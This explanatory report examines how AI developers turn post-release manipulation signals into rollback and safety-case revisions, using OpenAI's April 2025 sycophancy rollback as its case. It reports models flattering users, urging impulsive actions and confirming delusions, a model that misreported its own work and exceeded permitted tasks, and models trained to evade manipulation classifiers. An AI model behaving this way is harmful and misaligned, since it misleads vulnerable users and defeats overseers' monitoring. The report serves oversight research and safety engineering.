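# Decision rules that link signs of manipulation in a deployed AI model to rollback and safety-case revision

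## What is a decision rule for manipulation signals, and why does a safety case need one?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, test each model before release. They also monitor it afterwards by running automated classifiers over conversations, reading users' complaints and investigating reports of serious incidents. Regulators call this post-market monitoring. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary EU code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), it runs from the day a model goes on the market until its retirement. This monitoring can reveal that a model is manipulating its users.

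A decision rule states in advance what action the developer will take when a signal reaches a given level, who will take it and by when. A signal is any observation after release that bears on whether the model manipulates its users. It may be a complaint, a serious incident or a rise in the flag rate, which is the share of conversations that a classifier marks as possibly manipulative. The actions range from containment, a quick and reversible step that limits harm while staff investigate, to retraining the model. Rollback falls between the two and replaces the deployed version with an earlier one. OpenAI rolled back ChatGPT in April 2025 after an update made it excessively flattering.

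### Manipulation and its neighbours

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a post for the AI company Google DeepMind, King (2026) contrasts two models that talk to someone about a health decision. One supplies facts, and the person chooses well. The other uses fear to push the person into an ill-informed choice that damages their health. King's colleagues Akbulut, Elasmar and others (2026) say in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the difference lies in the process. Rational persuasion is open about its aims and offers facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On their account, manipulation wrongs the listener even when it fails, because it attempts to subvert their judgement. They treat whether it also leads to a bad outcome as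 a separate question.

Philosophers have struggled to draw that line exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most proposed definitions into three families and gives difficulties for each. Defining manipulation as influence that escapes the target's notice excludes nagging and guilt trips, which almost everyone notices. Defining it as trickery excludes peer pressure, and defining it as pressure short of coercion excludes quiet misdirection. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad, because it would then include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

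In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined two of these ideas, proposing that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't explain what the two halves have in common. That gap is tolerable for a reviewer marking transcripts, since each half gives the reviewer something to look for. The working definition here is close to Rudinow's. Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs or choices that works by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving them good reasons.

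The definition leaves out intent by design, although many others include it. Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" circumventing the capacity to reason, and *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in multi-turn conversations, ties manipulation to the manipulator's predefined goals. A complaints team cannot quickly determine whether a language model has goals in that sense. Recital 29 of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is a precedent for not requiring intent, since it covers systems with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour.

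Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interests. It overlaps with manipulation. A model that gives way when a user insists on a wrong date is sycophantic but not manipulative, because it hasn't changed the user's mind. A model that praises a reckless investment plan until a hesitant user goes ahead is both, because it has exploited the user's liking for approval. *CogManip* lists gaining trust through "excessive catering" as a manipulative tactic, and DarkBench, an earlier benchmark that Akbulut and colleagues describe, includes sycophancy among manipulative design patterns. A developer who sees sycophancy rise therefore has a reason to look for manipulation, but the rise alone doesn't establish it.

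The decision rules discussed here deal mainly with manipulation of the model's own users. Misuse by a third party is a different problem. For example, a fraudster may ask a model to write messages for a romance scam, and the victim reads them without ever using the model. Closing the fraudster's account is a sensible response. But when the model manipulates its own user, the account holder is the victim, and the model or its settings must change. Some cases fall in between, such as when a business builds a sales assistant on someone else's model and instructs it to hide what it is selling.

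Developers' and governments' documents often treat manipulation as a form of misuse. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocol for severe risks from its most capable models, classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm that threat actors cause with a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concentrates on people who use AI to manipulate others. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* describes the risk as "enabling" the distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. However, it also lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive among the possible sources of systemic risk, so it covers more than misuse by people.

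These frameworks understandably emphasize misuse, since they exist to prevent large-scale harm and a deliberate campaign is the easiest way to picture manipulation causing it. But a model that flatters lonely people does a little harm in each of a great many conversations. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society, but a severity threshold written for catastrophes will tend to miss it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly complains that some AI safety arguments define harm as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which leaves the psychological harms of sycophancy out of the analysis.

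The emphasis also shapes the evidence. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, one version of the model was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics towards a covert goal. The milder version also had the covert goal, but it was not instructed to manipulate and was explicitly told not to deceive. An ordinary assistant that has become ingratiating through its training has no hidden goal supplied by someone else, so results of this kind bear on it only indirectly. This is one reason observation after release matters so much for manipulation of users.

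### What the safety case claims

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition from a British defence standard, which ties the argument to a given application in a given environment. A case for a homework helper therefore does not carry over to a companion app, even if both run on the same model. AISI expects a mix of evidence, including experiments, conceptual and mathematical arguments, facts about the company and the setting, and failed attempts by a red team, whose job is to break the safeguards. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and have since spread to other fields, including the car industry and healthcare.

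Suppose a developer wants to argue that users of its chat assistant face an acceptably low risk of manipulation by it. A simple safety case might rest on four claims:

1. The model rarely manipulates.
2. Safeguards stop most of the manipulation that remains.
3. Monitoring would detect a rise.
4. The response would limit the harm.

Tests before release can support the first two claims. A developer can run the model through thousands of simulated conversations, count the manipulative replies, and count how many of them a filter catches. The third claim needs evidence about the monitoring itself, such as a trial in which staff plant known manipulative conversations in the traffic and see how many the classifier flags. The fourth is harder to support because it is a prediction about what the developer will do at a time when the new version may be popular, the data may be ambiguous, and the engineers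 who could withdraw it may be busy with the next release.

Some invented figures show how much hangs on that forecast. Say the assistant has a million conversations a day, the model produces a manipulative reply in one conversation out of every thousand, and safeguards stop four out of five of these. Then 200 manipulative conversations a day reach users. Now an update raises the underlying rate fivefold, and the number reaching users goes to 1,000 a day. The total harm from the bad update follows from a short product:

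manipulative conversations that reach users = conversations per day × rate of manipulation × share that safeguards miss × days until the fix

The first claim limits the rate, the second limits the share that safeguards miss, and the third and fourth limit the number of days. If the monitoring team notices the rise on day two but the company argues about it until day sixty, 60,000 manipulative conversations will have reached users, even though the monitoring worked as described in the third claim. Detection reduces harm only if someone acts on it, so unless a particular person must do so, the number of days has no upper limit and the third and fourth claims add nothing to the argument.

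Feakins and colleagues find a version of this gap in the wider literature on AI safety cases. They point out that in established safety engineering, engineers begin the safety case with the design and maintain it until they take the system out of service. Much of the work on frontier AI concentrates on the decision to deploy, and relies on the argument that a model is safe because tests before release found nothing bad. Safety engineers call a case that nobody consults after approval "shelf-ware". Their field also has the role of risk owner, who must decide whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. A decision rule specifies what the risk owner has to do and by when.

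A decision rule also connects the measurements to the safety case's argument. Safety engineers call a measurement a safety performance indicator when it is tied to one claim and has a threshold that shows when the claim no longer holds. They call a finding that would undermine a claim a defeater. In the invented example, the fivefold rise refutes the first claim as the developer wrote it. Restoring the old version protects users, but it does not explain why the new version passed the tests.

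### The parts of a complete rule

A rule that can do this work has nine parts:

- signal: what staff measure, and in which product
- baseline: the level they expect when nothing has gone wrong
- threshold: the level at which a stated step becomes compulsory
- time window: the period over which they measure, or for which the signal must persist
- confirmation step: the check that the rise is real
- action: what changes for users
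- responsible person: a named post with the authority to act
- deadline: the time allowed for each step
- condition for lifting the action: what must be true before the restriction ends

The rule includes a confirmation step because manipulation is hard to define. A classifier that looks for appeals to fear will flag some honest warnings about smoking, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged outputs and judge whether they are manipulative. The condition for lifting a rollback is easy to forget when writing the rule and awkward to improvise later, when people who want the new version back will be pressing for it. For a single grave incident, some parts of the rule become very simple (the baseline is zero and the threshold is one), but it still needs a person, a deadline and an action.

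A developer might instead write, "We monitor the model after release and respond as appropriate." This rule has a vague action and none of the other eight parts, and no observation could show that the developer had broken it. Published frameworks contain similar wording. Google writes that its safety cases and mitigations "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring", and that material updates to a safety case go to "the appropriate governance function" for review. The passage establishes that a review takes place, but not what finding would start one, which body conducts it or how long it may take.

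A complete rule for the chat assistant, again with invented numbers, could read as follows:

> The flag rate in the consumer app is normally 0.10 per cent. If it stays above 0.15 per cent for 24 hours, the duty analyst gives a random sample of 200 flagged conversations to two trained reviewers, who report within 12 hours. If they judge 60 or more manipulative (in an ordinary week they find about 30), the head of deployment safety restores the previous version for all users within 6 hours of the report. The rollback ends when a corrected version's flag rate has stayed below 0.11 per cent for seven days in a trial with 5 per cent of users, and the owner of the safety case has signed a revised argument.

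An outsider could check afterwards whether the company had followed this rule. The rule also lets the company put a number in the fourth claim. The window, the review and the rollback together take at most 42 hours, so at 1,000 manipulative conversations a day, the bad update would produce about 1,750 of them before the company withdrew it, compared with 60,000 at the company that argued for two months. That figure assumes the classifier detects the rise immediately. A slower drift that levelled off at 0.14 per cent would never trigger the rule, however many users it affected.

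## What happened when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update in April 2025?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the short post announcing the withdrawal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a fuller account of the tests before launch, the suspected cause and the day-by-day response. In a blog entry of the same title, Willison (2025) compared this account to the post-mortem that engineers write after an outage.

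OpenAI described the fault as sycophancy, and much of it was only that. But the company also wrote that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Replies that feed a user's anger until the user acts on it are manipulative as well as sycophantic. OpenAI has not published how many conversations were sycophantic or how many were manipulative.

### The decision to launch

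OpenAI puts an update through several checks before release. Offline evaluations score the model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. Experienced staff talk to the model at length, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations come next, followed by an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives a small number of users the new version and looks at their ratings and patterns of use. The safety evaluations could stop a release, but they dealt mostly with harm that malicious users might do. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), which it used more to track progress than to block launches. It did not measure sycophancy in this process, although its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on the chatbot.

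The April update did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test liked it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the good results and launched the update. A week later, it called this decision "the wrong call".

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the winning candidate HH. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

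That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account, which said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion on Slack never reached the formal test results. The remedy depends on whether anyone had recognised the problem. If nobody had, OpenAI needed a better test, and could have used the sycophancy evaluation that its competitor Anthropic developed in 2022. If its own specialists had, it also needed a rule for what to do when specialists and metrics disagree. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

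### Why the update flattered users

OpenAI refines its chat models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a weighted set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer the more agreeable reply. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It stressed that each change had looked beneficial individually.

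Two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, so training favours honesty. OpenAI then gives user ratings 30 per cent of the weight, and users rate the honest reply at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. The honest reply still scores higher overall, by 0.71 to 0.69. A second change, perhaps a better memory for personal details, makes the flattery more convincing and raises its user rating to 1.0. On its own, this change would not have affected training, because user ratings would not have been part of the reward. With both changes, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.71. A developer who tested each change separately would have approved both. OpenAI did find that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

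The preference for agreeable replies also undermined the A/B test. Training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, which is also what the test measured, so a good result was likely even if the model had become sycophantic. In a safety case, the ratings from training and from the test would look like independent evidence even though they shared the same bias.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI gives the following sequence:

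- Thursday 24 April: the rollout begins.
- Friday 25 April: the rollout is complete, and staff spend the next two days monitoring early usage, user feedback and internal signals.
- Sunday 27 April: it is clear that the model's behaviour falls short of expectations, and late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt.
- Monday 28 April: a full rollback to the previous version begins, and it takes about 24 hours.

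A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Willison (2025) compared the prompts from before and after OpenAI's patch and found that the new one instructed the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old prompt had included a phrase about matching the user's vibe, which some observers blamed for the sycophancy. OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase was not the cause and that the patch was a temporary workaround. The patch served as containment until the rollback. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for a later model, explains that system prompts are easy to modify but have less effect than changes to training.

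The rollback took about 24 hours, even though it was a switch between two existing versions, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The hypothetical rule for a chat assistant given earlier allowed six hours, which would have been too short for ChatGPT. About four days passed between the end of the rollout and the end of the rollback. OpenAI has not published the other figures needed to estimate any harm over that period.

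The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version, a late March update that staff called GG. OpenAI did not want to lose that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further.

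OpenAI had also received warnings in March, when Altman and other leaders got a rush of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and not yet for signs of psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those cases do not establish that sycophancy was the cause, or which version was involved.

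HH provoked immediate public mockery for replies such as telling one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. GG was sycophantic in less obvious ways, and OpenAI left that fault in place for months. ChatGPT did not get a markedly less validating default model until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August.

### The nine parts of a rule in April 2025

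The table sets OpenAI's public account, supplemented by that of Hill and Valentino-DeVries, against the nine parts of a complete decision rule.

| Part | What OpenAI had or did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Early usage, user feedback and unspecified internal signals, but no sycophancy evaluation in the deployment process | Existed in part |
| Baseline | No figure for the normal level of sycophancy | Not reported |
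| Threshold | A judgement that behaviour fell short of expectations | Apparently improvised |
| Time window | Two days of monitoring after the rollout | Existed in practice; not clear whether planned |
| Confirmation step | No description of how staff checked the complaints | Not reported |
| Action | A prompt patch, then a return to the March version | Means existed; choice apparently improvised |
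| Responsible person | No named person or post | Not reported |
| Deadline | No time limit for the decision or the rollback | Not reported |
| Condition for lifting | No score or test that a corrected update had to pass | Not reported |

OpenAI may have had internal procedures that it did not publish, such as an engineer on call with authority to reverse an update. It is less likely to have had a numerical threshold for sycophancy, because its deployment process had no evaluation that measured sycophancy. OpenAI's actions were the strongest part of its response. It had kept a working earlier version and could change the system prompt within hours, and a well-drafted rule would have been useless without those preparations.

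OpenAI could have measured sycophancy with a simple check during the A/B test, before most users had seen the update, by reviewing a random sample of replies from each version. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 per cent of replies from the old version, GG, were sycophantic and 6 per cent from the new version, HH. In samples of 1,000 replies each, reviewers would find about 20 and about 60. Chance alone would rarely push GG's count above 35, so the increase would be clear. But using GG as the baseline would have meant assuming that its own level of sycophancy was acceptable.

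### The commitments and what followed

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as formal grounds for blocking a launch. It would do so on the strength of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
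- let volunteers try some updates early
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

These promises would have changed the decision of 24 April, when OpenAI gave its metrics more weight than its testers' unease, but not its response over the following weekend. OpenAI did not set a level of sycophancy at which it would withdraw a model already in use, name who would decide, or set a time limit. The nearest it came was a promise to "keep moving quickly to fix issues". Focusing on launches is reasonable, since a blocked update harms nobody. But OpenAI conceded in the same post that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot problems. For problems the evaluations miss, a safety case would still have to rely on staff improvising as well as they did that April.

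OpenAI did build the sycophancy test, and it reported results in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the reward and the test used the same scoring method, part of the improvement may reflect GPT-5 learning to score well rather than becoming less sycophantic. Early measurements on real traffic are better evidence, and they showed sycophancy down by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. The GPT-4o that people were still using that summer was therefore sycophantic three to four times as often as its replacement.

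In October 2025 OpenAI introduced related evaluation sets and reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. By November its pre-launch review included mental health and emotional reliance, which means unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 on a deliberately difficult set of conversations about emotional reliance, against 0.986 for the version it replaced. OpenAI called this a slight regression, but the failure rate had risen from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent. Early measurements on real users also suggested a decline, with low statistical confidence.

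OpenAI launched the model anyway, noting that GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August 2025 version and promising to investigate further. This was consistent with its May promise, which was to treat behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch, not to block every launch where behaviour got worse. OpenAI also published the unfavourable numbers, which was an improvement on April. But it did not say how much worse the scores would have had to be to stop the release. OpenAI says it keeps measuring after launch to help decide whether it needs further safeguards, such as routing sensitive conversations to a safer model, but it gave no threshold for that step either.

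The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo included the goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. Daily return was also one of the measures on which HH had excelled.

OpenAI has done better on its promise about communication, at least in one later case. It publicly announced its May 2026 update of the default model, including changes as small as fewer gratuitous emoji, and let paying users keep the old version for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the company tested that model in long simulated conversations and found a decline on emotional reliance that was not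 statistically significant. The company also reported checking replies during online experiments and seeing no increase in undesirable ones.

The clearest example of a launch blocked over behaviour came in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a release planned for October after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. The decision also held back an improvement, since the model was less inclined to slack off on difficult tasks, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

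Deception was on the list of blocking concerns that OpenAI drew up in May 2025, so the decision to hold the model back is consistent with that commitment. But OpenAI was by then under scrutiny over security incidents involving its experimental models, so the commitment may not have been the reason. The decision also came before release, when OpenAI could do this without taking the model away from users who relied on it.

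## Which signals show manipulation after release, and what do they miss?

Developers have no direct way to count manipulated users. To tell whether a model has manipulated someone, an observer would need to know what the person believed beforehand, whether the reply was misleading or exploited a weakness, and often what the person did next. A chat log contains only part of this, so developers rely on indirect signals: classifier flag rates, complaints, thumbs ratings, usage patterns, incident reports, outside tests and follow-up surveys.

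### Classifier flag rates

A flag rate usually comes from a second language model that compares each conversation with written criteria. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest published study of this kind, used 1,499,397 random conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. It measured "disempowerment potential" rather than manipulation. A conversation has this potential if it could lead users to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

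A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each one from none to severe for each kind of distortion. For distortion of reality, letting a minor factual error pass counted as mild, and confirming a delusion or fabricating information counted as severe. When it gave a rating of moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as expressions of regret.

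Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic reports rates of 1 in 2,100 for severe distortion of value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for severe distortion of actions in its summary of the study. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, about a tenth of those rated moderate or severe for reality distortion, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice rarely return to the chat to report it. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion at the 0.076 per cent rate.

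Reality distortion is the category closest to manipulation. Action distortion is further from it, because writing a user's whole message to their partner on request may be unwise but does not deceive the user. In one group of severe reality distortion cases, Claude told frightened users that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". Anthropic stresses that these users "are not being passively manipulated", because they seek such verdicts and accept them. Under the definition used here, such replies can still be manipulative, because users may beg for confirmation out of the same weakness that the reply exploits. The reality distortion category also misses manipulation through true statements, such as dwelling on a lonely user's fear of being abandoned.

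OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts something different. It estimates how many of ChatGPT's users show signs of distress or attachment:

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

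The categories overlap, and the message figure for suicide uses a wider definition that includes implicit signs. The Australian Psychological Society used a total of 800 million weekly users to convert the first two user figures into 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These figures describe users, not the model. A user with mania counts the same whether ChatGPT steers him towards a doctor or confirms his delusions. OpenAI reported only a relative change in the model's behaviour in real traffic. After an update, replies that fell short of its standards became 65 to 80 per cent less common, depending on the category, but OpenAI did not say how common they had been. The prevalence figures still indicate how many especially vulnerable people a manipulative update could reach within a week.

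The choice of denominator can change a reported rate by an order of magnitude. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a million conversations in March and April 2026, kept 639,000 from distinct users, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these, rising to 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality. The same cases make up about half of one per cent of all 639,000 conversations. Both figures are correct, but if a developer switched between them, sycophancy would appear to rise or fall sharply even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

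A change in what people ask can also move a flag rate. Relationships made up 12 per cent of the guidance conversations. If that share doubled while Claude behaved the same on every topic, the overall sycophancy rate would rise from 9 to about 11 per cent. The mix also differs between products. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, relays a New York Times report that about 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them about relationships or other interpersonal problems. OpenAI has not published that figure, and its definition may be broader than Anthropic's, which gave 6 per cent for Claude. A flag rate for each topic is therefore more informative than a single overall rate.

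Sharma and colleagues compared their classifier, Opus 4.5, with a human labeller on 50 English-language conversations, each rated on seven scales. The two gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time. Agreement within one level can still hide a large error in the number of severe cases. Moderate cases are several times as common as severe ones, so a classifier that rated every moderate case as severe would greatly inflate the severe count while staying within one level. In a separate check, the small screening model had discarded 12 per cent of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe for at least one distortion.

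OpenAI describes a similar problem. It has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of rare cases, and when a condition is rare enough, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases. A developer has to correct for this before setting a threshold. Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too, since clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

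Even a real rise in a manipulation signal may have no clear cause. Sharma and colleagues applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models could have caused the increase, although it built up over months instead of jumping at release. Users may also have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles, or better models may have drawn fewer ratings about simple failures, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. To separate such explanations, a developer needs to randomly assign users to the old and new versions over the same period.

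### Complaints and ratings can move the wrong way

The complaint rate, which is the number of reports in a day divided by active users or conversations, is simple to collect. It works well for faults that people notice, such as the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update, which users were mocking within days. Complaints are less useful for detecting successful manipulation, because people who have been deceived do not yet know there is anything to complain about.

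Complaint counts can mislead badly because they can fall while the number of people manipulated rises. In an invented example, an update manipulates 10,000 people, one in ten of them realises it, and one in twenty of those complains, so the company receives 50 complaints. The next update is subtler and manipulates 20,000 people, but only one in 25 realises it. If one in twenty of those complains, as before, the company receives 40 complaints.

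The Claude data contain evidence of this lack of awareness. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 conversations in which users adopted conspiracy theories and other distorted beliefs that Claude had validated. Some of these users cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most still expressed belief rather than regret. In the wider data, many of the persecution stories were built so that any event could count as confirmation, leaving believers little chance of discovering the error.

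Some people do find out that they were manipulated. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* features ChatGPT users who later described their own delusions. Complaints will over-represent manipulation that events can expose, such as a promised meeting that doesn't happen on the given date, compared with claims about a secret surveillance operation, which have no such date.

Grateful messages can matter as much as complaints. In March 2025, people emailed Sam Altman about ChatGPT's revelations. They were not complaining, so a team that counted only negative reports would have filed their emails as praise. Relatives and friends may also notice a change before the user does, so a reporting form open only to account holders excludes some of the people best placed to report it.

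Thumbs ratings have the same weakness, and it has been measured. Sharma and colleagues found that, among rated Claude.ai conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the whole sample, for all three kinds of distortion. The share fell well below that baseline when users had acted on Claude's words and there were signs of regret, but it stayed above the baseline when users had adopted a false belief.

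That split supports the view that ratings reflect harm only once the user has recognised it. However, each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have been rewarding some other part of it, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more honest reply. Anthropic adds that people who give ratings may differ from other users and tend to rate conversations that were notably good or bad. Despite these limits, a developer should not treat high or rising ratings as evidence of safety, though a sudden fall is worth investigating. If the model had become better at flattery, the developer would expect ratings and flags to rise together.

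### Why a training reward stops being a check

In April 2025, thumbs ratings were part of the training reward. Training on any signal makes it a less reliable measure of the model's quality, because the model learns to give better replies but also replies that score well only by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

The same thing can happen to a manipulation classifier. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier catches 80 per cent of crude manipulation but only 20 per cent of subtle manipulation, and that each kind occurs 100 times in a million conversations. It flags 100 of the 200 cases. The developer then trains the model to avoid flags. Crude cases fall to 10, but subtle ones rise to 150 because the training hardly penalises them. The classifier now flags 38 of the 160 cases. Flags have fallen by 62 per cent, but manipulation has fallen by only 20 per cent.

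Developers rarely train on raw ratings alone. They often use a preference model, which learns from people's choices between replies and then scores new replies during training. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models gave higher scores to disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to pick the best from progressively larger groups. The share of disempowering replies among those picked barely changed as the groups grew, whereas it would have risen if the model favoured them. This preference model, which was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, did not show the bias found in the thumbs ratings, but it did not reduce the behaviour either. The grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies that looked equivalent, so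 the true result could differ somewhat.

Anthropic's later work on relationship advice shows how hard it is to keep a check independent. Anthropic says it built artificial relationship scenarios, had Claude write two replies to each, and used another instance of Claude to grade the replies against its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. It then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

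The test used real conversations, which kept it usefully separate from the artificial scenarios used in training. But a Claude model also graded the test. If Claude models all tend to overlook the same behavior, such as flattery that looks like thoughtful agreement, both the training and the test would have missed it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

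The practical remedy is to keep at least one signal out of training. That signal could come from a sample judged by people whose verdicts never reach the training team, or from a classifier built by another organisation. The protection weakens if the developer repeatedly compares candidate models on this signal and releases the one that scores best, because selection, like training but more slowly, favours models whose manipulation the signal misses.

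### Usage patterns

Session length, messages per day and daily return are available almost immediately, and staff can compute them without reading conversations. For example, The Indian Express article *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* cites OpenAI's first report on teenage use, which found that average use was under 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2 per cent of teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager paused or ended the chat within five minutes.

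The average is the least useful of these numbers, because a small group of very heavy users hardly affects it. The 2 per cent figure comes closer to isolating the people of interest. The reminder figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, since many chats would have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random group.

Some evidence supports watching long sessions. The severe cases that Sharma and colleagues describe often ran for dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and most groups of conversations with reality distortion grew worse as they went on. OpenAI has also said that its safeguards need strengthening in long conversations. But a programmer may spend three hours debugging with no risk of manipulation, and a single reply can persuade someone to stop taking a medicine, so session length is best used to decide which conversations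 a classifier should examine more closely.

Companies that treat daily return as a commercial target also have a conflict of interest. They will find it hard to treat a rise in return visits as a warning unless a rule made beforehand requires someone to investigate it. For example, the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had won its A/B test partly because users came back more often.

### Incident reports from the press, courts and clinicians

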